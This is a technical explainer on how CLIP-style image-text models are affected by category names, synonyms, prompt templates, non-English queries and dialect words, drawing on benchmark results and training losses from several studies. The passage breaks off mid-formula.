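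In most of the nine datasets tested, categories that appeared in fewer captions had lower accuracy. CLIP's accuracy was below 10 per cent for more than ten ImageNet categories, including the night snake. This correlation doesn't prove that the names cause the low accuracy, because a rare animal also appears in few training pictures. Changing only the name is a better test, since the model and the test pictures stay the same.

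The researchers replaced each category name with its most frequent synonym and kept OpenAI's standard templates. For example, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as common in the captions. With a small OpenCLIP model, average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 62.6 to 66.0 per cent. Accuracy rose from 68.0 to 76.6 per cent on Flowers102, but only from 62.9 to 63.6 on ImageNet and from 80.9 to 81.0 on a dataset of food photos. The gain on ImageNet was probably small because OpenAI had already spent about a year refining that dataset's category names by hand.

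However, frequency alone is a poor guide, because common words are often general and a general word may fit several categories on the list. For example, ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for "tiger", which a tagger could easily confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat". The researchers therefore discarded any synonym whose text vector was closer to another category's name than to its own. Without this step, accuracy fell to 50.5 per cent on ImageNet, and from 88.8 to 39.9 per cent on a dataset of 37 pet breeds.

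The best name therefore also depends on the other categories. "Big cat" might work well for tigers in a list of farm and zoo animals with no other cats in it. Someone who adds a category to a tagger may have to rename an old one.

### Averaging over templates

Another remedy is to keep the name and vary the words around it. OpenAI's researchers found that putting ImageNet names into "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 points compared with the bare name. Using 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and averaging the text vectors for each category added another 3.5 points. The tagger stores only the average for each category, so tagging a picture takes no longer than with a single prompt.

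A template can also settle which meaning of a word applies. Adding "a type of pet", for instance, resolves the ambiguity of "boxer".

Averaging works because each template shifts the text vector in its own way. Suppose that the vector for template j is

t_j = m + a + e_j

where m is the ideal vector for the category, a is an error caused by the name and e_j is an error caused by the template. If the template errors are independent and average out to zero, using P templates divides their variance by P. The error a is the same in every template, so it stays the same size however many templates the average includes. Template averaging should therefore make a tagger less sensitive to phrases such as "a photo of", but it does little about the choice between "sofa" and "couch".

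The benefit also varies between models. With the small OpenCLIP model in the 2024 study, one template raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.7 to 62.5 per cent, and averaging over OpenAI's templates raised it only to 62.9. In Gupta and colleagues' tests with BLIP-2, no template was best for every action. Averaging always beat the worst template and often beat the best one, so it is a sensible choice for anyone who can't test each template on labelled pictures. Developers can average the wordings of a search query in the same way.

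### Descriptions and sets of synonyms

A language model can also add a description to a category's name. The DCLIP method uses texts such as "a tiger, which has sharp claws", and CuPL has the language model write whole sentences about each category. *S³* (Yin, Wang et al., 2024) combines descriptions with synonyms.

S³ represents each category by a group of texts instead of one name. It builds and uses the group as follows:

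1. One language model lists synonyms for the category, and another lists visible features. The program combines every synonym with every feature, as in "A photo of a sunflower, which is a large, daisy-like flower".
2. The text encoder turns each combination into a vector. The program links any two vectors whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and keeps the largest linked group. This removes stray texts, such as those based on a wrong synonym.
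3. For each picture, the program finds the text in the group that is closest to the image vector, averages that text with its nearest neighbours in the group, and uses the picture's similarity to this average as the category's score.

The last step lets two pictures of the same flower match different synonyms for it. Yin and colleagues designed the method this way because similar training pictures often have very different captions. In one pair of chair pictures from LAION, the image vectors were 0.02 apart, but the text vectors were 0.37 apart because one caption was about stools.

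The table compares the methods' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The OpenCLIP figures come from the 2024 study of name frequency, and the CLIP figures come from Yin and colleagues, who re-ran the earlier methods. The CLIP model cuts pictures into smaller patches, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Category text | OpenCLIP, 32-pixel patches | CLIP, 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
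| Original name in standard templates | 62.9 | 66.74 |
| Most frequent synonym | 63.6 | 68.50 |
| DCLIP | 62.1 | 69.61 |
| CuPL | 63.7 | 69.08 |
| S³ | not tested | 69.65 |

DCLIP did slightly worse than the standard templates on OpenCLIP but almost three points better on CLIP. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues used a single template for the baseline instead of an average over many, which would inflate the gains in the right-hand column. Either way, S³'s lead over DCLIP is only 0.04 points, or 20 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

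S³ has a clearer advantage on specialised categories. Across ten other datasets, it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 63.45 to 70.04 per cent, and on Flowers102 from 67.28 to 81.36. Removing the filter for stray texts reduced the average to 68.50. Averaging the whole group, instead of only the texts nearest to each picture, reduced it to 69.32, and about 85 per cent of that loss came from Flowers102. So for most categories, a plain average of good synonyms works nearly as well as the more complex method.

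Adding descriptions does not make up for a poorly chosen name. In the 2023 species study, adding them to the Latin names in Semi-Aves raised the small model's accuracy only from 7.1 to 7.8 per cent, while switching to English names raised it to 39.8 per cent.

All these figures measure accuracy with one starting name per category, so they don't show how many tags would change with a different name. S³ should be more stable than using a single name, because a language model would probably generate similar, though not necessarily identical, lists of synonyms for "sofa" and "couch".

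### How many pictures is a name worth?

A few labelled pictures can make a tagger depend less on a category's name. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) give a simple model for combining the pictures with the name. They first centre the image vectors and the text vectors separately to remove the general offset between them. They then assume that a category's image vectors scatter around an unknown mean m with variance σ², and treat the name's text vector t as a noisy observation of the same mean, with variance τ².

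The average x̄ of n labelled images has variance σ²/n. The best estimate of m weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance, which is n/σ² for the images and 1/τ² for the name. Multiplying both weights by σ² gives

m̂ = (n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ².

The name therefore counts as much as κ labelled images. To measure κ, Bensaid and colleagues tried different values and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on validation pictures. The result was 4 for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and 8 for Perception Encoder. With κ = 4, the formula gives these weights:

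| Labelled images per category | Estimate of the mean | Weight of the name | Weight of each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | 100% | none |
| 4 | 0.5 x̄ + 0.5 t | 50% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.8 x̄ + 0.2 t | 20% | 5% |

If renaming the category moves its text vector from t to t′, the estimate moves by κ/(n + κ) times (t′ − t), where n is the number of labelled images. It moves the full distance with no labelled images, half the distance with 4 and a fifth with 16. This prediction follows from the formula, but Bensaid and colleagues did not test it with synonyms.

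With Perception Encoder's κ of 8, the name would still have a third of the weight at 16 images. The newer model isn't necessarily more sensitive to synonyms, though, because a high κ means that names lie close to the category mean relative to the scatter of the images, so two good names may also lie closer to each other.

A single κ for a whole model hides large differences between categories. OpenAI's researchers had earlier estimated how many labelled images per category a classifier needs to match zero-shot CLIP. The median over their datasets was 5.4, but the range was from less than one to 184. Names were worth less than one image in two datasets, including Flowers102, where better synonyms helped a great deal in the later studies. In the model's terms, a bad name has a large τ² and should get less weight than a good one.

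A tagger trained on enough labelled pictures doesn't need category names. Bensaid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on vectors from DINOv3, an image encoder with no matching text encoder. Its average accuracy on 11 datasets was 62.0 per cent with one labelled image per category and 86.2 per cent with 16, compared with 65.3 per cent for zero-shot CLIP. Renaming a category can't affect such a classifier, but someone has to label pictures for every new category.

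### When a correct synonym counts as an error

Tests of taggers can also count a correct synonym as an error. Suppose a tagger that can use any word from a large vocabulary tags 100 photos of sofas, choosing "couch" for 60, "sofa" for 30 and a wrong word for 10. Its accuracy is 30 per cent if the answer key lists only "sofa", but 90 per cent if the key also lists "couch".

This can happen even with a short, fixed list of categories. A standard dataset of textures has separate categories for "smeared" and "stained", which people use interchangeably, as Parashar and colleagues point out in their 2024 study. It also separates "dotted" from "polka dotted", though everything polka-dotted is dotted. A tagger that picks the other word in such a pair is marked wrong. The overlap may also help explain why accuracy on this dataset was only 10.9 per cent with unfiltered synonyms, compared with 59.9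 per cent with filtered ones.

Most evaluations limit the problem by giving the tagger the list of permitted names. Even tests of "open-vocabulary" segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, often work this way. The two that Yin and colleagues used have 150 and 20 named categories, plus "background" for everything else. S³ helped most when background counted as a category. On the 20-category test, it raised one system's score from 74.92 to 76.05 without background and from 50.50 to 63.36 with it. The score is the Jaccard similarity between the predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. The larger gain with background makes sense, since no single word describes everything not on the list.

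Another method is to merge the scores for related labels before evaluating the classifier. Some video datasets have a broad category "person", while ImageNet has only a few specific kinds of people, such as baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. Researchers testing ImageNet classifiers on those videos used the highest score among the specific categories as the score for "person". The same procedure works for synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch".

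Evaluators can also count a tagger as correct if the right name is among its first five answers. On ImageNet, this raises the best original CLIP model's accuracy from 76.2 to 95 per cent. The tagger gets credit when it ranks "stained" just ahead of "smeared", but also when it ranks the wrong breed of dog ahead of the right one, so the gain doesn't show how many of the errors were synonyms.

If a tagger can produce any word, someone has to decide which tags to accept for each picture. A short list of synonyms will reject some correct tags, while a looser list might accept "big cat" for a tiger in a test meant to distinguish tigers from lions.

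## What happens when the query is in another language?

The original CLIP finds few relevant photos when a query is not in English. In *PAMUK-BENCH*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) searched COCO photos with English captions and with translations into six other languages. CLIP's first ten results contained 33 per cent of the relevant photos for the English captions but only 3 per cent for the translations. With a multilingual text encoder, the figure for the translations was 26 per cent.

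### Equal recall, different results

A search system can be equally accurate in two languages and still return different images for the same query. The invented results below are for four captions in English and French, with two images per search.

| Caption | Correct image | English results | French results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | A | A, B | A, C |
| Red bus | D | D, E | F, E |
| Woman with an umbrella | G | H, J | G, H |
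| Bowl of fruit | K | L, M | N, L |

Recall at 2 is 50 per cent in both English and French, but only the English speaker finds the bus and only the French speaker finds the woman with the umbrella. Their result lists never share more than one image.

Recall in two languages only sets limits on how often both searches find the correct picture for the same query. If recall is r₁ in one language and r₂ in the other, that share is at most the smaller of the two and at least r₁ + r₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. *uCLIP* (Chung, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested a multilingual model called M-CLIP, whose recall at 10 was 54.8 per cent for both Czech and Croatian translations of COCO captions. Both languages could have found the correct picture for anywhere from 9.6 to 54.8 per cent of the captions. A gap in recall is more informative, because a difference of 20 points means that at least 20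 per cent of the queries succeeded in one language and failed in the other.

### CLIP with and without a multilingual text encoder

Gheorghe and colleagues started with 10,200 English texts, nearly all COCO captions, and existing judgements of which photos fit each one. They tested the small version of CLIP and a second version whose text encoder is XLM-R, a language model trained on text in many languages. They then trained each text encoder further, separately for each language, on translated captions from the same collection.

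Recall at 10 has a different meaning here than in the earlier sections. Several photos can fit one caption, and recall at 10 is the share of those photos that appear in the first ten results, averaged over captions. The published mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant photo, supports this reading. It is 0.471 for CLIP in English, but it could be at most 0.389 if 32.8 per cent were the share of captions with any relevant photo in the first ten.

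| Language | CLIP | CLIP, further training | CLIP with XLM-R | CLIP with XLM-R, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.8 | not tested | 36.1 | not tested |
| French | 9.2 | 29.9 | about 30 | about 37 |
| Italian | 5.1 | 27.1 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| Danish | 2.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 35.6 |
| Romanian | 1.5 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| Arabic | 0.3 | 13.9 | 22.1 | 31.1 |
| Hindi | 0.0 | 9.2 | 19.1 | 32.2 |
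| Average without English | 3.0 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 34.6 |

All figures are percentages. The two approximate French values are calculated from the averages because the published French row for the XLM-R version repeats those averages, apparently by mistake.

CLIP does best in French and Italian, perhaps because many of their words resemble English ones or because its training data included more text in these languages. Good performance in English doesn't carry over to other languages. BLIP-2 had the highest English recall in the test, at 39.5 per cent, but averaged only 3.6 per cent in the others.

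Further training raised the XLM-R version's average to 34.6 per cent, close to its 36.1 per cent in English. Gheorghe and colleagues conclude that such training recovers most of the gap between languages, but they didn't give the English model the same training. The training and test captions come from the same collection, so the model could learn the captions' style as well as the language. After further training, 21.7 per cent of the first ten photos were relevant in the other languages, slightly more than the 20.6 per cent in English without it. The same training would therefore probably produce some of the gain in English too, making the real gap wider than these figures suggest.

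Training a separate text encoder for each language also does nothing to make a query and its translation retrieve the same photos. Each encoder learns to match photos to captions in its own language, and the training never compares its vectors with those from another language's encoder.

### Copying the English vectors

M-CLIP, from 2022, ties the languages together directly. You, Kang and Jung (2026), in *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space*, describe its training, which needs no images. A translation program turns an English caption x into a caption x* in another language. CLIP's own text encoder, T, computes the vector of x, and a new multilingual encoder, S, learns to produce the same vector from x*. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for N captions is

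L_copy = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖T(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ*)‖²

This objective favours consistency as well as accuracy, because the closer a caption's vector is to its translation's, the less their scores can differ on any image. CLIP's image encoder stays the same, so the gallery images do not need to be encoded again.

The new encoder also inherits CLIP's sensitivity to English wording. CLIP may give "a kid on a beach" and "a child on a beach" noticeably different vectors. If the translation program renders both in French with "enfant", the training data pairs the same French sentence with two different targets. The squared error is smallest at their average, so the French sentence's vector should end up between the two English ones. If the program uses a different French word for each, the encoder learns to copy the difference.

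You et al. tested this approach on 2,000 photos with parallel captions in eight languages, including English. CLIP ranked the correct photo first for 12.1 per cent of the captions. Their version of M-CLIP did so for 50.1 per cent when trained on 2 million captions, and for 33.5 per cent when trained on only 1 per cent of that training data.

### What the topological loss adds

M-CLIP's loss treats each caption separately. You and colleagues argue that it can therefore lose the larger pattern of the embedding, such as which captions form a group. Their model, ToMCLIP, adds two losses that compare whole batches of captions:

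L = L_copy + 0.01 L_top + 0.01 L_dist

L_dist takes the distance between every two captions in English, subtracts the distance between their translations, and averages the squared differences.

L_top compares how the captions form groups in each language. Suppose the distances between three English captions are 0.2 for "dog" and "puppy", 0.9 for "dog" and "car", and 1.0 for "puppy" and "car". If one links all captions closer than some limit and slowly raises the limit, "dog" and "puppy" join at 0.2, and "car" joins them at 0.9. If the Korean translations of the same pairs have distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the groups merge at 0.5 and 0.6 instead, so the animals are less clearly separated from the car. L_top measures the difference between the two sets of merging distances.

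Neither new loss is enough without L_copy. If every Korean vector moved by the same amount in the same direction, both losses and the distances between Korean captions would stay the same, but the search results could change completely.

The improvement over M-CLIP is small. With the full training data, the share of captions whose correct photo came first rose from 50.1 to 50.8 per cent, and recall at 10 rose from 85.9 to 86.5. These figures come from a single training run, so chance could account for part of the gain. Adding one of the new losses worked about as well as adding both.

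ToMCLIP had a clearer effect on the geometry. You and colleagues sorted the distances between English category names and those between their Korean translations, then compared the two lists. The average difference was 0.392 for M-CLIP and 0.305 for ToMCLIP. But sorting discards which names each distance belongs to, so the lists could match even if different categories were close together in each language. The distance between the English and Korean sets of vectors, a more direct measure, fell by only about 4 per cent.

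### Training on pictures with captions in many languages

Another approach is to use CLIP's contrastive loss with captions in many languages. NLLB-CLIP (2023) takes its text encoder from NLLB, Meta's translation model, and trains it on translated captions while keeping CLIP's image encoder fixed. SigLIP 2 trains both encoders, but replaces CLIP's loss with one based on classifying each image-caption pair as a match or a mismatch. AltCLIP first learns to copy CLIP's English vectors, then trains on captioned images.

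Training on images can use captions that people wrote in their own language, rather than translations from English. But it brings the embeddings of a sentence and its translation closer only through the pictures they accompany, as the original CLIP does with two English wordings. It also requires captioned images in every language.

Early results varied widely by language. In Chung and colleagues' tests on translated COCO captions, NLLB-CLIP's recall at 10 was 42.9 per cent in Romanian, 31.3 in Czech, 25.1 in Croatian, 23.2 in Hungarian and 8.7 in Finnish. The captions were all translated from the same English texts, so apart from translation errors, the differences come from how the model handles each language.

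### Using English as a bridge

Chung and colleagues designed uCLIP for cases where neither captioned images nor translated sentences are available. It leaves CLIP and a separate multilingual text encoder unchanged and trains two small networks that map their vectors into a new shared space.

For each English sentence, CLIP's text encoder gives a vector e, and the multilingual encoder gives another vector, f. The program uses e to look for similar pictures in a store of 2 million images, and f to look for similar sentences in a store of 2 million captions in five languages. Instead of choosing one picture, it takes a weighted average of all their vectors uₖ:

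ū = Σₖ wₖ uₖ, where wₖ = exp(e · uₖ/0.01) / Σⱼ exp(e · uⱼ/0.01)

A picture whose cosine similarity to the sentence is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. The same formula with f gives m̄, an average of the stored captions. Although no stored caption belongs to any stored picture, ū and m̄ should represent roughly the same thing because the program found both with the same English sentence.

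The training objective is

L = L_English + L_matched + λ L_close

L_English is a contrastive loss that brings the new positions of e and f together. L_matched does the same for ū and m̄, and L_close pulls e towards ū and f towards m̄. The program also adds random noise to the vectors so that the networks learn to match regions instead of exact points. Removing the noise lowered recall at 10 on translated COCO captions from 53.3 to 48.6 per cent. Removing only L_English lowered it to 51.9 per cent, and removing only L_matched lowered it to 52.4, so having at least one of these two losses seems to matter more than having both.

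The claim that uCLIP needs no paired data applies only to this last stage of training. CLIP had already been trained on captioned images, and the bridge works only if the multilingual encoder already places sentences near their translations. uCLIP does about as well in Finnish, Hungarian and Romanian, which are missing from the store of captions, as in Czech and Croatian, which are in it. Its ability to handle Finnish must therefore come from the multilingual encoder.

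The table shows recall at 10, as a percentage, for image search on Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photos from around the world with captions that people wrote separately in each language.

| Model | Czech | Finnish | Croatian | Hungarian | Romanian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltCLIP | 20.2 | 8.7 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 27.3 | 17.5 |
| NLLB-CLIP | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.5 | 26.4 | 53.2 | 30.6 |
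| SigLIP 2 | 50.4 | 38.9 | 54.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| uCLIP | 62.8 | 67.4 | 76.2 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| M-CLIP | 66.8 | 74.7 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 77.5 |

M-CLIP is the best at image search, although it and AltCLIP are the oldest of these approaches. The models also differ in size and training data, so the ranking doesn't prove that copying English vectors is the best method. Chung and colleagues chose these five languages because the four older models did poorly in them, which makes the older models look worse than they would across all languages.

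Chung and colleagues emphasise the opposite task, finding a caption for a picture, in which uCLIP beat all the other models. But M-CLIP's results for that task look suspiciously low. On translated COCO captions, its recall at 10 was 39.3 per cent for finding captions and 53.5 per cent for finding pictures, whereas You and colleagues' version of M-CLIP was slightly better at finding captions than pictures. One possible cause is that M-CLIP's text vectors were not scaled to length one. This would change which caption ranks first for a picture, but not the order of the pictures for a caption.

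### Is the text encoder to blame?

When a model encodes pictures and text separately, a picture's vector doesn't depend on the query's language, so any difference between the results for a query and its translation must come from the text vectors. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) used this property to study where in a picture a model finds an object.

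One study tested two OpenCLIP models with XLM-R text encoders on 210 driving scenes and 11 nouns, such as "car" and "traffic light", in English and 12 other languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. The researchers made a heat map for each noun by computing its cosine similarity to every patch of a picture. They then measured the Jaccard similarity between the highest-scoring regions for the English noun and those for each translation.

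| Measure | Languages | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the English regions | Nine with plentiful data | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Overlap with the English regions | Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Highest score divided by the highest English score | Nine with plentiful data | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Highest score divided by the highest English score | Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish | 0.98 | 0.91 |

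The translated words scored nearly as high as the English ones, but often for a different part of the picture. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model has captured a word's meaning, which matters for filters that rely on a score threshold.

The larger model's agreement with English was 0.033 higher than the smaller model's in Arabic, but 0.056 lower in Basque and 0.076 lower in Luxembourgish. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that Arabic suffers mainly from how the software splits its words into tokens, which a larger model can overcome, while Basque and Luxembourgish are too rare in the training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing either the tokens or the data. The larger model's image and text encoders are both larger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of their sizes.

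The test measures agreement with English rather than accuracy, so if the English word "road" highlights the pavement and its Basque translation highlights the road, the Basque result counts as a failure. The study reports extremely strong statistical significance based on 2,310 noun-picture combinations per language, but these are far from independent observations because each language has only 11 text vectors. Comparing English synonyms such as "bicycle" and "bike" would show how much of the disagreement is specific to other languages.

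Chung and colleagues also combined SigLIP 2's unchanged image encoder with uCLIP's multilingual text encoder and its small added networks. Average recall at 10 on translated COCO captions in their five languages rose from 39.4 to 55.1 per cent. SigLIP 2's image vectors evidently contained enough information to find many pictures that searches with its own text encoder had missed.

### Do translated captions make the results look better?

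Most of these tests use translations of English captions, which are probably easier for the models than queries that people write in their own language. Gheorghe and colleagues told their translators to stay faithful to the English text, even if the result sounded less natural, because the judgements of which photos were relevant applied to the English captions. But a Hindi speaker looking for the same photo might mention different details, or use a word that has no close English equivalent.

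The translations in PAMUK-BENCH also resemble the text some models are trained on. M-CLIP was trained on machine-translated captions, and the PAMUK-BENCH translations began as machine drafts. For about a fifth of them, at least three of the six drafts were identical, and the researchers accepted that version without human correction.

The comparison between M-CLIP and SigLIP 2 doesn't clearly show an advantage from this similarity. M-CLIP's average lead in recall at 10 was 14 points on translated COCO captions, 30 on translated Flickr30k captions, and 26 on Crossmodal-3600, where people wrote the captions in each language. The datasets also contain different pictures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of translation.

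A single translation per language also hides differences in wording within that language. When three Romanian speakers corrected the same 100 drafts, pairs of speakers produced identical sentences only 42 per cent of the time on average, although the meanings were very close. Searching with all three versions would be a simple way to measure the effect of rewording in Romanian.

### Translating the query first

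A service can also translate each query into English and use an ordinary CLIP model. Chung and colleagues found that this took 480 milliseconds per query, compared with 24 milliseconds for uCLIP. Translation accounted for 459 of the 480 milliseconds. These times depend on the translation program and the computer.

In Gheorghe and colleagues' test, CLIP's recall was 32.8 per cent in English, while the XLM-R version averaged 26.0 per cent in the other languages without further training. Translating queries into English first would therefore give better results if translation errors reduced CLIP's recall by less than about a fifth. In the COCO-TP tests described earlier, translating captions into German and back lowered CLIP's combined recall by only 3 per cent. But German is easier for translation programs than many languages, and captions that closely follow an English original are unusually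 easy to translate back.

Short queries may be harder to translate because they give the translation program little context. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. If the program chooses "lawyer", a person looking for the fruit gets no useful pictures and can't see why.

Transliteration, which writes words in another alphabet, causes a different problem. Gheorghe and colleagues converted Hindi prompts into Latin letters for PixArt-Sigma, an image generator. On a CLIP-based measure of how well the images fit the English caption, it scored 6.2 with these prompts and 26.3 with English ones. Further training raised the 6.2 to 23.2, so the converted text contained most of the necessary information, but the model had to learn to use it. This is only indirect evidence about search, and people spell Hindi in Latin letters less consistently than a conversion program does.

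### Combining several languages

Instead of relying on one translation, a system can score each picture against several and combine the scores. SMALR, a multilingual retrieval model from 2020, combines the scores of a query and its machine translations. The simplest way is to average them. For m versions of a query with vectors v₁ to vₘ, the average score of an image u is

(1/m) Σⱼ u · vⱼ = u · ((1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ)

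The program can therefore average the text vectors first and search the gallery only once, though it still has to translate the query and encode each version.

Averaging scores across translations of a query reduces errors that differ between languages, but a weak language can make the result worse. If the errors in two languages' scores are independent, with variances a and b, the error of their average has variance (a + b)/4, which is smaller than a only if b is less than 3a. Adding a Hindi translation to an English query would probably harm the original CLIP's results, since it finds almost nothing in Hindi. A system can avoid this by giving less weight to languages in which it performs poorly. Averaging helps much less if all the translations come from the same mistaken reading of the query, because their errors are then not independent.

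De Curtò and colleagues propose using disagreement between languages as a warning. A system would run the same query in two languages and reject the result if the highlighted regions differ too much. The limit would be hard to set, because even the languages with plentiful data had an average overlap of only 0.61 with English in their results, so a strict limit would reject many correct results. The check would also miss any error that both languages share, whatever the limit.

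## What happens with dialect words and slang?

Replacing one word of a short prompt with its equivalent in another dialect of English lowered image generators' scores by 18 to 33 per cent, depending on the generator. Direct tests of dialect words or slang in image search are hard to find, but some of these generators use CLIP's text encoder, so their errors suggest what might go wrong in a search.

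### A test that changes one word

In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) compared Standard American English with African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They collected 1,126 dialect words from dictionaries and discarded those that were potentially derogatory or had no standard equivalent. They paired the rest with standard words, such as "kicks" with "sneakers", "loo" with "bathroom" and "sotong" with "squid".

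OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote prompts using the standard words, and the researchers then replaced those words with the dialect ones. The short prompts, such as "brand new kicks", generally have six words or fewer, and the detailed ones, such as "a little girl wearing a pair of stylish white kicks", have nine or more.

Two speakers of the dialect, who had each passed a quiz on it, checked every pair. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if both speakers agreed that the two prompts meant exactly the same and that the dialect prompt had no other reasonable reading in standard English. This removed 36 per cent of the prompts and left 4,200, half of them in standard English. The speakers' checks were much stricter than the automatic check that let "alloy" replace "metal" in COCO-TP.

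Twelve image generators and five video generators then produced pictures from both versions of each prompt. The main measure was VQAScore, in which a model that answers questions about pictures estimates the probability that a picture shows what a text describes. The researchers always used the standard prompt as that text, even for pictures made from the dialect prompt. They calculated the drop between the two scores as a percentage of the standard prompt's score, so a fall from 80 to 60 counts as 25 per cent. People also rated 5 per cent of the pictures, and across models the drops in their ratings had a correlation of 0.968 with the drops in VQAScore.

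The table shows the drops, in per cent, for two image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, uses the text encoder of a large CLIP model. OpenAI's gpt-image-1, from April 2025, was the newest model in the test.

| Variety of English | Stable Diffusion 1.5, short prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, detailed prompts | gpt-image-1, short prompts | gpt-image-1, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
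| British | 8.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| African American | 19.5 | 11.2 | 26.1 | 13.7 |
| Singaporean | 28.5 | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Chicano | 36.5 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 10.6 |
| Indian | 42.2 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 16.0 |
| Average | 27.1 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 11.0 |

All 17 models had smaller drops with detailed prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the extra context helps a model infer what the word means. That is plausible, but a detailed prompt also describes more things for the image to match. A generator that draws the girl correctly but omits the shoes has still matched much of the prompt, so the drop would shrink even if the context didn't help the model infer the word's meaning.

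The study's headline range of 32 to 48 per cent overstates the problem for most image generators. The lower figure is the VQAScore drop for one image generator, FLUX.1, and the upper is from people's ratings of a video generator, Wan 2.1. On VQAScore alone, the drops with short prompts ranged from 18 to 47 per cent, and nearly all the image generators had drops below 32 per cent.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion were no more robust to dialect words. Between version 1.5 and version 3.5 Large, the score for short standard prompts in the Indian English pairs rose from 81.3 to 88.7, while the score for the dialect versions rose only from 47.0 to 51.5. Scores also fell further when prompts contained more dialect words. In a separate test with 100 Indian English pairs, version 3.5 Large scored 88.7 with standard prompts, 56.2 with one dialect word and 37.6 with two or three.

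### From generators to search

If CLIP's text encoder represents "brinjal", the Indian English word for an eggplant, badly enough to spoil a generated picture, a search with the same encoder should also get worse results. But the percentages for generated pictures don't carry over to search. Stable Diffusion draws from the encoder's states at all the tokens, while a search uses only one vector for the whole text. Stable Diffusion also has to draw the eggplant, whereas a search for "a man selling brinjal" could find photos of market stalls from the other words alone, and some of those would happen to include eggplants.

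Zhou and colleagues also scored the pictures with CLIP, but again compared them only with the standard prompts, so these scores don't test CLIP on dialect. A simple, direct test would be to search a fixed gallery with both prompts in each of the 2,100 pairs and count how many pictures appear in the first ten results for both.

### Why "whip" is harder than "brinjal"

"Brinjal" has no other meaning in standard English, so a model that hasn't learned the word has little basis for interpreting it. "Whip" can mean a car in African American English, but its more familiar meaning leads to the wrong picture. Zhou and colleagues found that image generators tend to draw the standard meaning of such words even when the context makes it very unlikely. DALL-E Mini, one of the generators, failed to draw a car for "A man driving his whip". Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better with this prompt, although in some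 pictures the man's torso stuck out through the car.

Suppose someone searches for "a man with his whip", meaning his car, and the gallery has one photo of a man beside his car and another of a man holding a leather whip. "A man with his" fits both photos equally well, so an unknown word in place of "whip" would leave their scores roughly level. "Whip" might add 0.08 to the leather whip photo's score and only 0.01 to the car photo's, putting the wrong photo ahead by 0.07. Changing "with" to "driving" would favour the car, but perhaps not by enough. A real encoder doesn't simply add up the effects of separate words, but the context still has to outweigh the word's usual meaning.

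The benchmark's scores combine words like "brinjal" and words like "whip", so they don't show how much harder the latter are. The captions that models learn from do suggest a reason. Since OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, Zhou and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. For a dialect word d with no other standard meaning and its standard equivalent s, they calculated

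share = f(d) / (f(s) + f(d)),

where f counts how often each word occurs. If "eggplant" occurred 97 times and "brinjal" 3 times, the share would be 3 per cent. That count would be misleading for "whip", because most uses have nothing to do with cars. For words of this kind, the researchers read examples and counted the share that used the dialect meaning.

| Variety of English | Dialect word's share, no other standard meaning | Uses in the dialect sense, other standard meaning |
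|---|---|---|
| British | 37% | 26% |
| African American | 9% | 3% |
| Singaporean | 7% | 0% |
| Indian | 3% | 0% |
| Chicano | 1% | 0% |

For most generators, the varieties with the lowest shares also had the largest drops. Five varieties are too few to establish a cause. But with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the standard versions of the Indian English prompts scored higher than those of any other variety, so the Indian English words don't score badly simply because they describe things that are hard to draw.

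Even 3 per cent of the captions about a very common object could be thousands of captions. But for Indian and Chicano English words that also have a standard meaning, the researchers found no examples of the dialect sense. An encoder trained on such captions would have almost no opportunity to learn that sense.

### Teaching the text encoder new words

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by retraining the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and left the part that generates the image unchanged. They kept a frozen copy of the original encoder, T₀, and trained a new one, T, with three losses.

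The dialect learning loss moves each dialect prompt dᵢ towards the vector that the original encoder gave its standard version sᵢ:

L_dialect = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − cos(T(dᵢ), T₀(sᵢ)))

It is zero when every dialect prompt has exactly the direction of its standard equivalent. Used alone, it teaches the encoder that "whip" means a car and gives it no reason to remember the other meaning. The polysemy control loss therefore uses prompts mᵢ in which such a word has its standard meaning, and penalises any change in their vectors:

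L_polysemy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − cos(T(mᵢ), T₀(mᵢ)))

The last loss protects ordinary captions. It uses the frozen image encoder to compare each caption with 1,024 COCO images and turns the scores into probabilities, as the contrastive loss does. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of image j for caption i with the original text encoder and qᵢⱼ is the probability with the new one, then

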